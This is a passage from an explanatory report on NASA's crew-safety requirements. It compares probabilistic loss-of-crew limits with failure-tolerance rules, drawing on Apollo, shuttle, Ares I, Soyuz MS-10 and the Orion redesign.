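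NASA also sets a looser limit of 1 in 55 for loss of mission, which includes failing to dock or having to come home early. That is more than three times the probability it accepts for loss of crew.

### What "a specified degree of certainty" requires

Engineers do not know any of these inputs exactly, so they give each one a range of plausible values. A computer then repeats the calculation many times with different values from those ranges, producing a spread of possible answers. The requirement has to specify which part of that spread must meet the target.

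Suppose the engineers are unsure whether the heat shield's material is sound. They think there is a 90% chance that it is, in which case a shield failure would kill the crew on 1 mission in 2,000, and a 10% chance that it isn't, in which case the risk is about 1 in 182. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is the 1 in 1,000 in the table. The other three sequences add another 1 in 1,000. The capsule's total risk is then about 1 in 667 if the material is sound and about 1 in 154 if it isn't, and the weighted average is 1 in 500.

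With the same design and analysis, this capsule can pass or fail depending on how much certainty NASA requires. It easily meets a requirement that its mean risk be no worse than 1 in 270. But it fails if engineers must be 95% certain that the risk is lower than 1 in 270, because there is a 10% chance that the real figure is 1 in 154.

NASA defines a probabilistic criterion as a limit and the certainty with which a programme must meet it. The 2023 standard does not set one level of certainty for every programme, so whoever writes the requirement has to specify both. For flights to the station, the Administrator chose the mean in a 2011 memorandum that Dezfuli and colleagues cite. The commercial crew documents follow that choice, so a company passes if the mean of its calculated distribution is no greater than the limit.

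A mean partly reflects bad possibilities, because even a small chance of a very high risk raises it. But it does not show how likely the spacecraft is to exceed the risk limit, which is what the safety panel wanted to know when it asked for confidence intervals. NASA was stricter elsewhere in the same document, where it requires a company to demonstrate, with 90% confidence, a 99.73% probability that a spacecraft will stay controllable. Demanding confidence levels for loss of crew would be harder, since some of the largest uncertainties concern accidents that nobody has modelled.

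### Why flying cannot confirm the number

If the true risk is 1 in 270, the chance that *n* flights in a row bring their crews home is (269/270)^*n*. That chance falls below 5% at 808 flights, so NASA would need about that many flights without a loss to be 95% confident that the risk was lower than 1 in 270. If one of the flights lost its crew, the number needed would rise to about 1,280.

NASA requires a commercial crew system to be able to fly two station missions a year. At that rate, 808 flights would take 404 years. Confirming the looser Artemis limit of 1 in 30 in the same way would take 89 flights without a loss, but in March 2026 NASA planned two landings in 2028.

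The shuttle's 135 flights were too few to establish its risk precisely. If the risk had been constant, two losses in 135 flights would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 555 to about 1 in 19 per flight. Even a vehicle with a true risk of 1 in 270 would have about a 9% chance of losing two or more crews in that many flights. The shuttle's risk also changed over time because NASA kept modifying the vehicle.

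Flights on which nobody dies still provide evidence about the risk. A leaking valve or a scorched seal can reveal that an input to the calculation was too optimistic, and engineers can then recalculate. In 2010 NASA planned to do this for commercial crew by assessing the significance of each anomaly and updating its own risk estimate. This corrects individual inputs, but it cannot show that the calculation includes every important way of losing the crew.

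### Apollo's abandoned risk analysis

NASA's first attempt to calculate the risk of a Moon landing was a full PRA, which put the chance of landing someone on the Moon and returning them safely at less than 5% (Jones, 2019, *Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk*). The NASA Administrator feared that if the results became public "the numbers could do irreparable harm", so NASA cancelled the work and avoided numerical risk assessment afterwards.

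According to a participant whom Jones quotes, the team that designed the overall Apollo system also estimated at the time that 30 astronauts would die for every three who returned safely. The team got this result even assuming that every part of the system worked at least as well as anything before it and that rockets failed at half the lowest rate ever achieved.

Apollo then landed on six of its seven attempts. If each attempt had had only a 5% chance of success, the odds of doing that well would have been about 1 in 10 million. Either the analysts' inputs were badly wrong or NASA changed the system a great deal after the estimate. Jones favours the second explanation, at least in part. He argues that awareness of the danger, heightened by the 1967 fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test, led everyone on the programme to concentrate on reducing it. If he is right, the estimate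 was useful even though it was a poor forecast.

Jones argues that NASA drew the wrong conclusion from Apollo's success. The head of Apollo reliability and safety decided that "statistics don't count for anything" and that careful design reduced risk. NASA carried that attitude into the shuttle programme, where nobody estimated the risk of the whole vehicle during the original design. Jones blames this for some of the shuttle's most dangerous features, such as seating the crew beside the fuel tank and boosters instead of above them. Cost and weight also pushed the designers towards those choices, so an honest estimate might not have changed them, but it would have made the risk harder to ignore.

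### Shuttle predictions against the record

The shuttle's two-failure rule required subsystems to keep working after their most critical component failed, and to keep the crew safe after the two most critical had failed. NASA produced quantitative risk estimates mainly because outside requirements forced it to. It planned to launch the Galileo probe to Jupiter on a shuttle, and an accident could have scattered the plutonium in the probe's power supply.

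Jones describes how much the figures depended on who chose them. One contractor found that solid-fuel rocket boosters had failed about once in 40 times, but its NASA sponsor used "engineering judgment" to replace that rate with a much lower one. The contractor then reported that the risk of losing a shuttle during launch was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A second study, for the Air Force, criticised the substitution and concluded that the boosters' record suggested a failure rate of around 1 in 100. In 1985, engineers at Johnson Space Center put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000. The failure of a seal in one of *Challenger*'s boosters destroyed the shuttle in January 1986.

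The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Of about 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

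The full record allows a rough test of these views. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than 1 in a million. The engineers' estimates were therefore in the right range and the managers' were not, although the engineers whom Feynman asked already knew about *Challenger*. For the contractor's launch estimate, only *Challenger* counts, because *Columbia* broke up during re-entry. At 1 in 1,000 per launch, the chance of at least one loss in 135 launches would have been about 13%, so a loss would have been unlikely but plausible. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been about 1.3%.

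NASA adopted PRA for the shuttle after *Challenger*, and Jones reports that it produced a realistic figure of roughly 1 in 100. That figure was about right for the later shuttle but not for the early one. Williams, Ross and Nieberding report in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* that assessments made about a dozen years after the first flight gave failure probabilities many times lower than those analysts reconstructed after the shuttle retired.

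The largest omission was in the list of accident scenarios. Dezfuli and colleagues cite a NASA retrospective that found that the risk from unknown or underestimated scenarios was initially at least three times the risk from those that engineers properly understood. A PRA that assessed every understood scenario perfectly would therefore have given at most a quarter of the actual risk. On *Challenger*, hot gas escaping past a seal reached the external fuel tank, and on *Columbia*, foam from the tank punctured the wing. In both accidents, one part of the vehicle damaged another in a way that had little to do with how the designers meant them to work together, and testing parts separately tends not to reveal such interactions.

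Williams and colleagues attribute much of the optimism to the neglect of human causes. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a zero instead of a one in an exponent in the flight software. The people checking the software did not understand it well enough to notice, the tests used default values instead of the real ones, and launch-site staff who saw something odd did not pursue it. A failure rate for the rocket's hardware would not have included these human errors.

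One paper proposes scoring a programme on the human and organisational weaknesses that caused past accidents. In a trial on the Titan IV with a Centaur upper stage, the method predicted a failure rate of 4.46%, against an actual 6.67%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the method relies on expert scores for a programme whose outcome was already known, and some of the individual scores were far apart. The paper also acknowledges an opposing view, that nobody can put a probability on future human actions because they depend too much on the circumstances.

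### Why NASA keeps both kinds of requirement

The best argument for the number is that engineers can use it to decide what to fix. In the hypothetical capsule, halving the chance of heat-shield damage would reduce the total risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 667, while halving the chance of main parachute failure would reduce it only to 1 in 526. If the programme has mass or money for only one of the two, engineers can use the calculation to choose between them, whereas the failure-tolerance rule doesn't rank them.

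Calculated risks are more trustworthy for comparing designs than for predicting deaths. If engineers have underestimated a hazard that two designs share, both totals are wrong, but the safer design may still have the lower total. Dezfuli and colleagues similarly credit PRA with showing which known accidents matter most and how systems compare, but doubt that it can measure a system's actual risk. Groen adds that the targets made programmes consider total risk early in design and ask whether traditional rules suited a new kind of mission.

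Comparisons can still be misleading if one design is much less familiar than the other. Groen notes that most of the risk in a new design comes from what engineers have not yet learned about it, rather than from random failures. Estimates in past programmes generally assumed a mature system whose early faults had been found and corrected. A figure of 1 in 270 calculated on that assumption is weak evidence of the risk on the first crewed flight.

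NASA's position is that a calculated value cannot establish safety on its own, and that some fixed rules should stay because the agency cannot validate a design driven by reliability analysis alone. The flight arithmetic and the shuttle's history both support this. Most of the early shuttle's risk came from scenarios that analysts had missed or underestimated.

The failure-tolerance rule helps with those scenarios because a backup can work even if nobody predicted why the primary would fail. Dezfuli and colleagues say that engineers can find and reduce known risks through quantitative analysis, but that against unknown risks they depend mainly on broad measures, such as designs that withstand unexpected stress and stay safe when something inside them fails.

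They also suggest reserving part of the allowed risk for accidents that the analysis has missed. If the unknown risk were three times the known risk, as on the early shuttle, a spacecraft with a calculated risk of 1 in 270 would have an actual risk of about 1 in 68. To keep the actual risk at 1 in 270, NASA would have to require a calculated risk of 1 in 1,080. It could relax that requirement as flights and tests exposed the hidden problems. The company would have to show that its known risks met the stricter figure, and NASA would have to show that the reserve was large enough.

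In 2014 NASA was still studying how to set such a reserve, and its thresholds did not specify one. Its 2015 and 2017 commercial crew requirements compare the calculated mean directly with the limit.

NASA's broader policy has since moved further from fixed rules. Guidance from March 2025 describes a shift from complying with prescribed requirements towards making safety cases, in which a programme sets objectives and argues from evidence that it has met them (NASA, 2025). The human-rating standard still imposes both kinds of requirement.

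## Abort and crew survival, required by rule and credited in the number

NASA does not count a launch abort system toward meeting the failure-tolerance rule, but it fully credits the system in the loss-of-crew calculation. It separately requires a spacecraft to be able to abort during launch, however reliable its rocket is. That requirement is now deterministic, but the original 1998 version was stated as a probability.

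### From a probability to a rule

NASA's 1998 requirements set two probabilities for crew survival, which *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* reproduces. The chance of bringing a programme's crews home safely over the programme's lifetime, by any means including escape, had to exceed 0.99. If a crew had to use the escape system at any point from the launch pad to landing, their chance of returning safely had to be 0.99.

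Read literally, the programme-wide figure was far stricter than NASA's later limit of 1 in 270 for commercial flights. For a programme that flew 135 times, as the shuttle did, a 0.99 chance of never losing a crew would require a risk of about 1 in 13,400 per flight.

Engineers on the Orbital Space Plane then studied whether an escape system could reach 0.99 and concluded that it probably could not. They also found it hard to quantify the conditions a crew would face while escaping a failing rocket. NASA dropped the probability requirement in 2003 and worked out a replacement over the next five years.

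| Year | During launch | Later in the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | An escape system that gives the crew a 0.99 chance of safe return | The same system, through to landing |
| 2003 | Some combination of abort and escape, with no stated coverage | The same, unless analysis shows that the crew does not need it |
| 2005 | A way to survive any failure at any point, with abort preferred to escape | Abort or escape in orbit; on the way down, design features that still allow a landing, then escape |
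| 2008 | Abort from the pad to orbit, at least after complete loss of thrust or loss of control | No mention of escape; other requirements cover failures during entry |

The 2005 version was the strictest about covering the whole ascent. It allowed no "black zones", periods in which the crew would have no way to escape. It ranked abort first, because the crew stays inside a vehicle built to bring them home, and ejection last.

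NASA was also reacting to the shuttle, which in theory could abort at almost any point in its ascent, but only if enough of its main engines were still running. It had no way to carry the crew away from a failing booster, so *Challenger*'s crew could not abort when a booster failed. The 2005 directive therefore required an abort that would work without the main engines and with the rocket out of control, which in practice meant designers had to provide a way to remove the crew from the rocket.

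By 2008 every design in the Constellation programme used a capsule that could separate from its rocket, so NASA deleted the references to escape. It kept loss of thrust and loss of control because many other failures end in one or the other. A burst fuel line and a failed computer can both leave a rocket without thrust, and the same abort can deal with either. Some engineers thought these were the only two conditions a rocket had to monitor. NASA considered this a mistake because other failures that could require an abort were just as likely.

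### What the rule now requires

NASA's 2023 standard keeps the same two conditions and includes rules on who or what starts an abort. The spacecraft must monitor the rocket and abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophe, because a person may not have time to react. The crew and the ground controllers must each be able to start an abort, since they may have information that the automatic system lacks. The crew must also be able to override an automatic abort, unless doing so would cause a catastrophe. If a rocket carries explosives to destroy it when it strays towards populated areas, the command to destroy it must trigger the abort and leave the capsule enough time to get clear.

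The standard sets no minimum success rate for aborts. NASA accepts that some failures will give no warning and that a crew may not survive all of them, and asks only for "the best possible chance". A system that would save the crew in 60% of rocket failures could therefore meet the rule, and so could one that would save them in 95%. The difference appears only in the loss-of-crew calculation, where NASA expects programmes to consider how well the survival equipment would work in the conditions and time available during an accident.

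After launch, a spacecraft must be able to bring its crew home without help from Earth, whether from Earth orbit, on the way to the Moon or from lunar orbit. The crew must also be able to abort a descent to the lunar surface. NASA's goal is for an abort to be possible throughout the descent, but each programme decides how much of the descent to cover. The section on lunar ascent is empty and reserved for future use, although nobody could rescue a crew stranded on the Moon.

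### No credit in one requirement, full credit in the other

An abort system cannot serve as a backup under the failure-tolerance rule, because losing the rocket is itself a catastrophic event. But it lowers the calculated risk of losing the crew, which for the ascent is roughly

chance of losing the crew = chance that the rocket fails × chance that the abort fails.

Suppose one rocket fails on 1 flight in 25 and has an abort system that saves the crew 95% of the time. Its risk of losing the crew during ascent is 1/25 × 1/20, or 1 in 500. Another rocket fails on 1 flight in 100, but its abort system works 80% of the time. Its risk is 1/100 × 1/5, which is also 1 in 500. A limit on ascent risk alone would give NASA no reason to prefer either rocket, even though the first fails four times as often.

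| | Less reliable rocket | More reliable rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rocket failure | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 |
| Abort effectiveness | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of losing the crew | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| The same, if abort effectiveness is really five points lower | 1 in 250 | 1 in 400 |
| The same, if the abort system never works | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of at least one rocket failure in 20 flights | 56% | 18% |

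The calculated risk to the crew depends much more on an accurate estimate of the abort system's effectiveness for the less reliable rocket. If engineers have overestimated that effectiveness by five percentage points, the actual risk is double what they calculated. A crew would also probably need the abort system within the rocket's first 20 flights.

The failure-tolerance rule limits this dependence. If the failure of one valve could blow up the rocket, designers can't justify leaving out a backup by saying the capsule would escape. They have to control the hazard in the rocket itself, which should make the rocket fail less often. The rule was less clear before 2008. NASA's 2005 directive excluded emergency equipment from failure tolerance but did not expressly exclude abort, and engineers on the Ares I rocket considered electronics with three or four strings, depending on whether abort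 counted toward failure tolerance.

The rule does not cap how often a rocket may fail. A rocket could comply and still fail on 1 flight in 25, for example through structural failures, which the rule exempts under certain conditions. NASA's commercial crew requirements would still exclude such a rocket, because they limit the probability of loss of mission to 1 in 55.

Denying credit for abort can also be inefficient. For the more reliable rocket, raising abort effectiveness from 80% to 90% would halve the ascent risk, and so would halving the rocket's failure rate. If improving the abort system took less mass and money, a designer who only had to meet a loss-of-crew probability would choose that. A designer who also had to follow the failure-tolerance rule would still have to add any backups it required in the rocket, even if they reduced the risk less than a better abort system would.

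### How engineers estimate abort effectiveness

Abort effectiveness is the probability that the crew survives, given that the rocket has failed. It depends on how much warning the system gets, how large an explosion follows, how far away the capsule is when the blast arrives, and whether it can then land safely.

Maggio and Hall (2009), in *Safety & Reliability Assessment of Delta IV EELV Based Crew Launch Options*, estimated crew survival in an abort for NASA's Orion capsule on six versions of the Delta IV, a rocket built for satellites. For each possible failure, their model calculated the size of the explosion from the propellant left in the rocket, how well the fuel and oxidiser would mix, and whether one stage would set off another. It then calculated how far away Orion had to be to survive the pressure wave and compared that with the distance the capsule could cover. If Orion was far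 enough away, the model counted it as clear of the explosion and then assessed its re-entry and recovery.

They also gave the Ares I project's own estimates for comparison.

| Rocket | Chance of mission loss during ascent | Abort effectiveness | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned Delta IV, not human-rated | 1 in 102 | 80% | 1 in 535 |
| Delta IV with a similar layout, human-rated | 1 in 169 | 80% | 1 in 865 |
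| Delta IV with a new four-engine upper stage | 1 in 197 | 75% | 1 in 779 |
| Delta IV with a resized Ares I upper stage | 1 in 184 | 81% | 1 in 982 |
| Delta IV with the full Ares I upper stage | 1 in 193 | 83% | 1 in 1,155 |
| Delta IV with no upper stage | 1 in 200 | 73% | 1 in 744 |
| Ares I | 1 in 459 | 84% | 1 in 2,850 |

The Delta IV with no upper stage was the least likely of the six to fail, but it was the most dangerous of the five human-rated versions. Removing the upper stage eliminated a source of failures but put the capsule closer to the boosters. The full Ares I upper stage made the rocket slightly more likely to fail, but its length separated the crew from an exploding booster. The lower stages also carried 30% less propellant and burned for less time.

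These estimates rest on strong assumptions. Maggio and Hall assumed that the abort starts at the instant of failure, with no delay or advance warning, and that the abort motor accelerates the capsule at 10 g for two seconds. Ignoring gravity, drag and the rocket's own motion, the capsule would travel about 50 metres in the first second and about 200 metres in two. A half-second delay could therefore leave it much closer to the explosion, and half a second of warning would help by a similar amount.

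In the main analysis, an exploding lower stage had a 75% chance of setting off the stage above. In a sensitivity case where it always did so, abort effectiveness for the safest Delta IV fell from 83% to 81%, and the risk to the crew rose from 1 in 1,155 to 1 in 1,004. In another, keeping the abort motor attached for the whole upper-stage burn, instead of discarding it early, raised effectiveness to 85% and reduced the risk to 1 in 1,327. Small changes in effectiveness matter because the risk depends on the share of aborts that fail, which rises from 17% to 19% when effectiveness falls from 83% to 81%.

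The model checked only whether the capsule would escape the explosion's pressure wave. A capsule that escapes the pressure wave can still be hit by debris or lose its parachutes to heat from burning propellant.

### The argument over Ares I

Experts at a December 2009 hearing disagreed about how far to trust such estimates, as recorded in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Ensuring the Safety of Human Spaceflight* (2010). Congress was then deciding whether NASA should keep building Ares I or pay companies to fly astronauts to the space station.

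Joseph Fragola, a risk analyst who had worked on the 2005 NASA study that led to Ares I, put the rocket's abort effectiveness at 84%, the same as the project's June estimate. But he thought the rocket, which had never carried anyone, would fail on 1 flight in 200 instead of the project's 1 in 459. He therefore put the risk to the crew at about 1 in 1,300, more than twice the project's estimate of 1 in 2,850. The 2005 study had estimated 1 in 1,918.

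Fragola still concluded that Ares I was two to three times safer than the alternatives, because he had assessed them all on the same basis. Mixing figures from different studies would make that advantage look smaller, since his 1 in 1,300 for Ares I is only slightly better than the 1 in 1,155 that Maggio and Hall gave the safest Delta IV.

He argued mainly that a crew needs a rocket whose failures leave time to escape, whereas a satellite is lost however the rocket fails. He expected the first stage of Ares I, a single solid-fuel booster, to fail more often by burning through at a joint or the casing than by exploding. Maggio and Hall likewise assumed that only 30% of the booster's uncontained failures would end in an explosion, and calculated that its blast would be at most one-twentieth as powerful as the combined blast of the Delta IV's three lower stages.

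Bretton Alexander, who represented commercial spaceflight companies, told the House Committee on Science and Technology that calculations could not account for most causes of past accidents, such as human error and design flaws. He wanted rockets to have a record of successful cargo and satellite flights before carrying people, and pointed out that the Atlas V had succeeded on all 19 of its launches. He also objected that NASA's 2005 study had considered only rockets large enough for Orion, not the smaller ones that could carry a simple capsule to the space station.

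Fragola replied that the shuttle had also had a long run of successes before *Challenger*. (He said 25, but *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight.) He was right on this point, because nineteen successes in a row are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as about 1 in 7. But Alexander's objection also stands, because early estimates of the shuttle's risk were far too low. Both men had an interest in the outcome. Flight experience cannot settle the question, because Ares I never carried a crew.

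They agreed that a crewed rocket needed a good escape system. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, argued that reliability was not enough and a crew needed "a fighting chance" if something went wrong, whether or not anyone had anticipated it. Fragola added that an abort system should never be "used as a crutch" for an unreliable rocket, which is close to the reasoning behind the failure-tolerance rule.

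The witnesses differed in their confidence in the blast models. Jeff Hanley, who managed the Constellation programme, said that engineers could now calculate abort effectiveness with "remarkable speed and accuracy". Apollo's engineers had relied on a few tests and on comparisons with pilots escaping from military aircraft. Fragola claimed only "reasonable accuracy" and called the calculation complicated. When they spoke, NASA had not yet run its first test of Orion's abort system, which it planned for March 2010.

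### False alarms

An abort is itself dangerous, so a system that triggers one too easily can kill a crew whose rocket was working. Fragola said designers had to balance warning time against the threat of false alarms and the force of acceleration on the crew.

Suppose the more reliable rocket in the earlier example aborts needlessly on 1 flight in 200, and 1 in 20 of those aborts is fatal. False alarms would add 1 in 4,000 to the risk, raising it from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 444. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce that part of the risk, but the system would react later to real failures.

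Thomas Stafford, another witness, had faced this decision in 1965 as the pilot of Gemini 6. The engines of its Titan II rocket ignited and then shut down on the pad, but the capsule's instruments indicated that it had lifted off. If the rocket had left the ground, it was about to fall back and explode, and the crew should have ejected. Stafford and his commander, Wally Schirra, did not eject, and the rocket had not moved. Stafford told the committee that the rocket's failure-detection system and the crew's decisions had prevented a death. The 2023 standard still allows for such judgement by letting the crew override an automatic abort.

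### Soyuz MS-10

On 11 October 2018, a Soyuz rocket launched from Kazakhstan carrying the Russian cosmonaut Aleksey Ovchinin and the NASA astronaut Nick Hague. About two minutes into the flight, one of its four side boosters failed to separate properly and struck the central stage. The rocket had just discarded the escape tower on its nose, so the abort system used a second set of motors, on the shroud around the spacecraft, to pull the crew clear. Their capsule followed a ballistic path and landed about 20 minutes after launch, with both men in good condition. Russian investigators traced the failure to a separation sensor bent during the rocket's assembly.

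This was the sort of human error that Alexander had said calculations tend to miss. The abort system did not depend on anyone predicting the error, because it responded to the rocket breaking up, whatever the cause. By NASA's definitions, the flight was a catastrophic event but not a loss of crew.

NASA's 2023 standard justifies the abort requirement partly by citing past launch failures. It counts three crewed rockets that failed catastrophically on the pad or during ascent, one shuttle and two Soyuz, and notes that abort systems saved both Soyuz crews. The passage probably predates the 2018 Soyuz MS-10 abort, since NASA copied the standard's requirements from its 2017 directive. Adding MS-10 would make three successful aborts out of three. That is good evidence that aborts can work, but three cases are too few to show how often they do. An abort system that saved the crew only half the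 time would still have a 1 in 8 chance of succeeding three times in a row.

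## How backups were traded for mass in the Constellation programme

A second backup usually weighs about as much as the first but often adds far less safety. This became a serious problem for Constellation, NASA's 2005–2010 programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Its Orion capsule was too heavy for its Ares I rocket, partly because NASA's 2005 directive called for spacecraft to survive any two failures. Engineers removed backups, then used risk estimates to decide which to put back. In 2008 NASA lowered the agency-wide minimum to surviving one failure.

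### Why a second backup adds less than the first

If strings of equipment failed independently, three strings that each fail on 1 mission in 1,000 would all fail on 1 mission in a billion. But common causes can disable every string at once. Engineers call the share of a string's failures that come from such causes the beta factor.

For illustration, suppose that each string fails on 1 mission in 1,000 and that 5% of those failures disable all the strings. A common cause then disables everything on 1 mission in 20,000, however many strings there are. The other 95% of failures are independent, so the probability of losing both strings in a pair is

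(0.95 × 1/1,000)² + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/19,600.

For three strings, the first term is a cube instead of a square, and the total is about 1 in 20,000. The first backup makes losing the function almost 20 times less likely, but the second removes only 2% of the remaining risk.

The result depends heavily on how reliable a single string is. In this table, the beta factor stays at 5% and only the failure rate changes. The figures are again illustrative.

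| One string fails | Two strings both fail | Three strings all fail | Remaining risk removed by the third string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 20,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,690 | 1 in 2,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 71 | 1 in 171 | 58% |

In the last row, two separate failures are more likely than a common-cause failure, so a third string is well worth having. This second backup is more useful on a long mission because each string has more time to fail. The electronics on Ares I had to work for about nine minutes of flight, while Orion's had to work for weeks or months.

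The beta-factor model may also make extra strings look less useful than they are. It assumes that a common cause always disables every string, although a manufacturing flaw might affect two of them and not the third. Miller, Leggett and Kramer-White (2008), in *Design Development Test and Evaluation (DDT&E) Considerations*, a report from NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, instead estimated how likely each string is to fail once the earlier ones have failed. They used data from nuclear power plants because few spacecraft have enough strings to measure this. Their estimates were 57% for a third string and 65% for a fourth, both with wide ranges of uncertainty. At 57%, a third string would reduce the risk in the table's first row from 1 in 19,600 to about 1 in 34,000.

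Miller and colleagues concluded that a dissimilar backup would reduce the risk much more than a third or fourth identical string, even if the backup worked only 90% of the time. Adding such a backup to the pair of strings in the first row would reduce the risk to 1 in 196,000, as long as it did not share the pair's weaknesses.

### Backups that add risk

Anderson, Stott and colleagues argued in a 2008 conference paper, *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy*, that extra equipment can also make a system less reliable. Anderson was the chief safety officer for the upper stage of Ares I at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The first stage and the upper-stage engine came from older designs that were hard to change, so engineers looked to the rest of the upper stage for weight savings.

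The simplest example is a valve that fails to open 1 time in 20. If that failure would be catastrophic, a one-failure rule requires a second valve beside it, so that the fluid has another path. If flow at the wrong time would also be catastrophic, each path needs a second valve in line with the first, so that either can stop the fluid. The design now has four valves, and both valves on a path must open for fluid to pass. The right-hand column uses a beta factor of 3.09%, from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission database.

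| Arrangement | Valves | Fails to open, without common causes | Fails to open, with common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single valve | 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Two paths, one valve on each | 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 256 |
| Two paths, two valves on each | 4 | 1 in 105 | 1 in 95 |

The four-valve design has four times the mass of the single valve, and it fails to open almost three times as often as the two-valve design. But these figures cover only failures to open, and the extra valves also make the fluid less likely to flow when it shouldn't. The example shows that protecting against one failure can make the opposite failure more likely, but it doesn't show that using four valves is a mistake.

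NASA ran into this conflict when it planned how to fight fires on the space station. A central tank would supply carbon dioxide to each rack of powered equipment, with two valves per rack in case one failed to open. But an accidental release could suffocate the crew, so the rule also required protection against that, which raised the number of valves to four per rack. NASA rejected the design as too costly and complex, and chose a portable extinguisher that the crew could connect to a port on the front of a rack. Anderson and colleagues were not sure that this was the best solution, because it depends on a person.

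On the Ares I upper stage, eight small valves controlled the large ones that fed hydrogen and oxygen to the engine. The large valves had to stay shut during the 130-second first-stage burn and then stay open during the 430-second upper-stage burn. Engineers studied a proposal to save weight and money by replacing all eight control valves with a single one of a different type. They calculated that the single valve was less likely to fail than the set of eight, even though the stage would no longer tolerate a valve failure. The most reliable of the four designs they compared had more failure tolerance than the single valve but less than the original eight. The paper ranks the designs without giving their failure probabilities, so it does not show how much following the failure-tolerance rule would have reduced reliability.

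The equipment that manages backups can also fail. Jones notes in *Design for Reliability (DfR) in Space Life Support* that automatic switching needs extra sensors, controllers and programming, which introduce new kinds of failure, including common-cause failures.

### Three strings or four on Ares I

The electronics on Ares I compared their results by voting, so the rocket could safely lose two strings if it had four, but only one if it had three. Three strings would satisfy the 2005 directive only if a launch abort counted as protection against the second failure, and the directive was unclear on whether it did.

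Engineers used estimates of the risk of losing the mission to help them choose. Anderson and colleagues report that in September 2006 the engineers assumed the rocket as a whole could fail on no more than 1 flight in 500. They then asked how reliable the electronics had to be before further improvement stopped mattering, and settled on a failure rate of 1 in 20,000. If the rest of the rocket failed on 1 flight in 500, electronics that reliable would raise the total failure rate only to about 1 in 488.

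A later study modelled the three-string and four-string designs in detail and concluded that a fourth string would add negligible reliability because of common-cause failures. The three-string electronics would cause the loss of about 1 mission in 15,000 with a beta factor of 2.5%, the figure for electronics in the shuttle's risk assessment, and 1 in 7,200 with a beta factor of 10%. Reaching 1 in 20,000 would have required a beta factor of around 1%, which might not have been possible, since the shuttle had needed decades of development to reach 2.5%.

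Three strings therefore missed the goal set in 2006, but this hardly affected the rocket's overall risk. Even with electronics that failed on 1 flight in 7,200, that risk would have been about 1 in 468. Constellation's safety board approved the change to three strings.

### Orion's weight problem

Orion's designers at first followed the two-failure rule strictly, even though the 2005 directive allowed exceptions. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, this made the capsule's weight problem worse, because teams working separately gave their systems three or four redundant strings.

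The stigma attached to waivers may have discouraged staff from asking for exceptions. The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident had criticised NASA for letting waivers become permanent, and staff had learned to avoid them. But NASA also required Constellation to record any adaptation of a requirement in a waiver or similar document. NASA's *Constellation Program Lessons Learned Volume I* (2011) describes the resulting process as nearly insurmountable.

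Orion's project manager, Skip Hatfield, told Space.com in *Tossing Orion* that the spacecraft was back within its weight limits after being about 1,350 kilograms overweight. But in June 2007 engineers finished an analysis showing that it was about 2,500 kilograms (11%) above its payload target and would be about 2,000 kilograms (7%) too heavy at lift-off, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *More Stringent Entrance Criteria Needed for Project Life-Cycle Reviews* (2008).

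Orion's weight was limited by how much Ares I could lift and how heavy a capsule the parachutes could land. *Saving spaceship Orion* (Harris, 2007) reported that the Moon version had only half the launch margin of the space station version. Ares I could in theory launch the Moon version, but only with some of the spacecraft's failure tolerance removed. According to *Orion Systems Engineering Lessons Learned* (Do, 2009), a student presentation at MIT, engineers found in early 2008 that Ares I would vibrate during launch, and every solution added weight to the rocket and left less for Orion.

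In June 2007 the Orion managers at NASA and its contractor, Lockheed Martin, agreed to start again from a minimal design called the Zero Base Vehicle. Engineers removed everything that was not vital to a Moon mission and recorded each item in a database. Systems needed for the crew's safety kept enough equipment to survive one failure, and systems needed only to complete the mission kept no backups. The engineers then ranked the removed items and put some back as the weight limits allowed. In the first round of these "buy-backs" they concentrated on safety, and in the second they considered everything else in the database.

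Hatfield told Defense Daily that the demand for two redundant strings in every critical system had become "almost a dogma". His teams started with one backup, weighed the result, and used PRA and other methods to find where the design was too weak. Sometimes they concluded that the second backup was necessary. More often they found a lighter device that could do a simpler version of the job in an emergency.

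Removing one piece of equipment often made others lighter. With fewer electronic boxes, Orion needed less power, so it could have smaller solar panels and lighter power-distribution equipment. Fewer boxes also gave off less heat, so its radiators could be smaller.

The redesigned capsule could still survive two failures in several high-risk systems, including its avionics. Other systems lost their second backup. The life-support system, for example, went from tolerating two failures to one in 2007 because of the capsule's overall weight (Scull, 2008, *Status of the Orion Environmental Control and Life Support Architecture*).

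Where a critical system tolerated only one failure, engineers connected its strings so that it could often keep working, with reduced function, after a second. Suppose two cooling strings each have a pump and a controller. If the strings are separate, losing the pump in one and the controller in the other stops all cooling, but if either controller can run either pump, the remaining controller can run the remaining pump.

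Jones gives a formula for this kind of gain. If two independent strings each fail on 1 mission in 100, the crew loses both on 1 mission in 10,000. If each string consists of four equally reliable parts, and each part can replace its counterpart in the other string, the risk falls to 1 in 40,000. The connections between strings add little hardware compared with a third string, but they can fail or spread a fault from one string to the other.

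The engineers also planned an emergency return in case the capsule lost its active cooling or its computers. For re-entry, they designed a series of progressively simpler steering methods, ending with a ballistic entry that the crew could control by hand.

### What the redesign achieved

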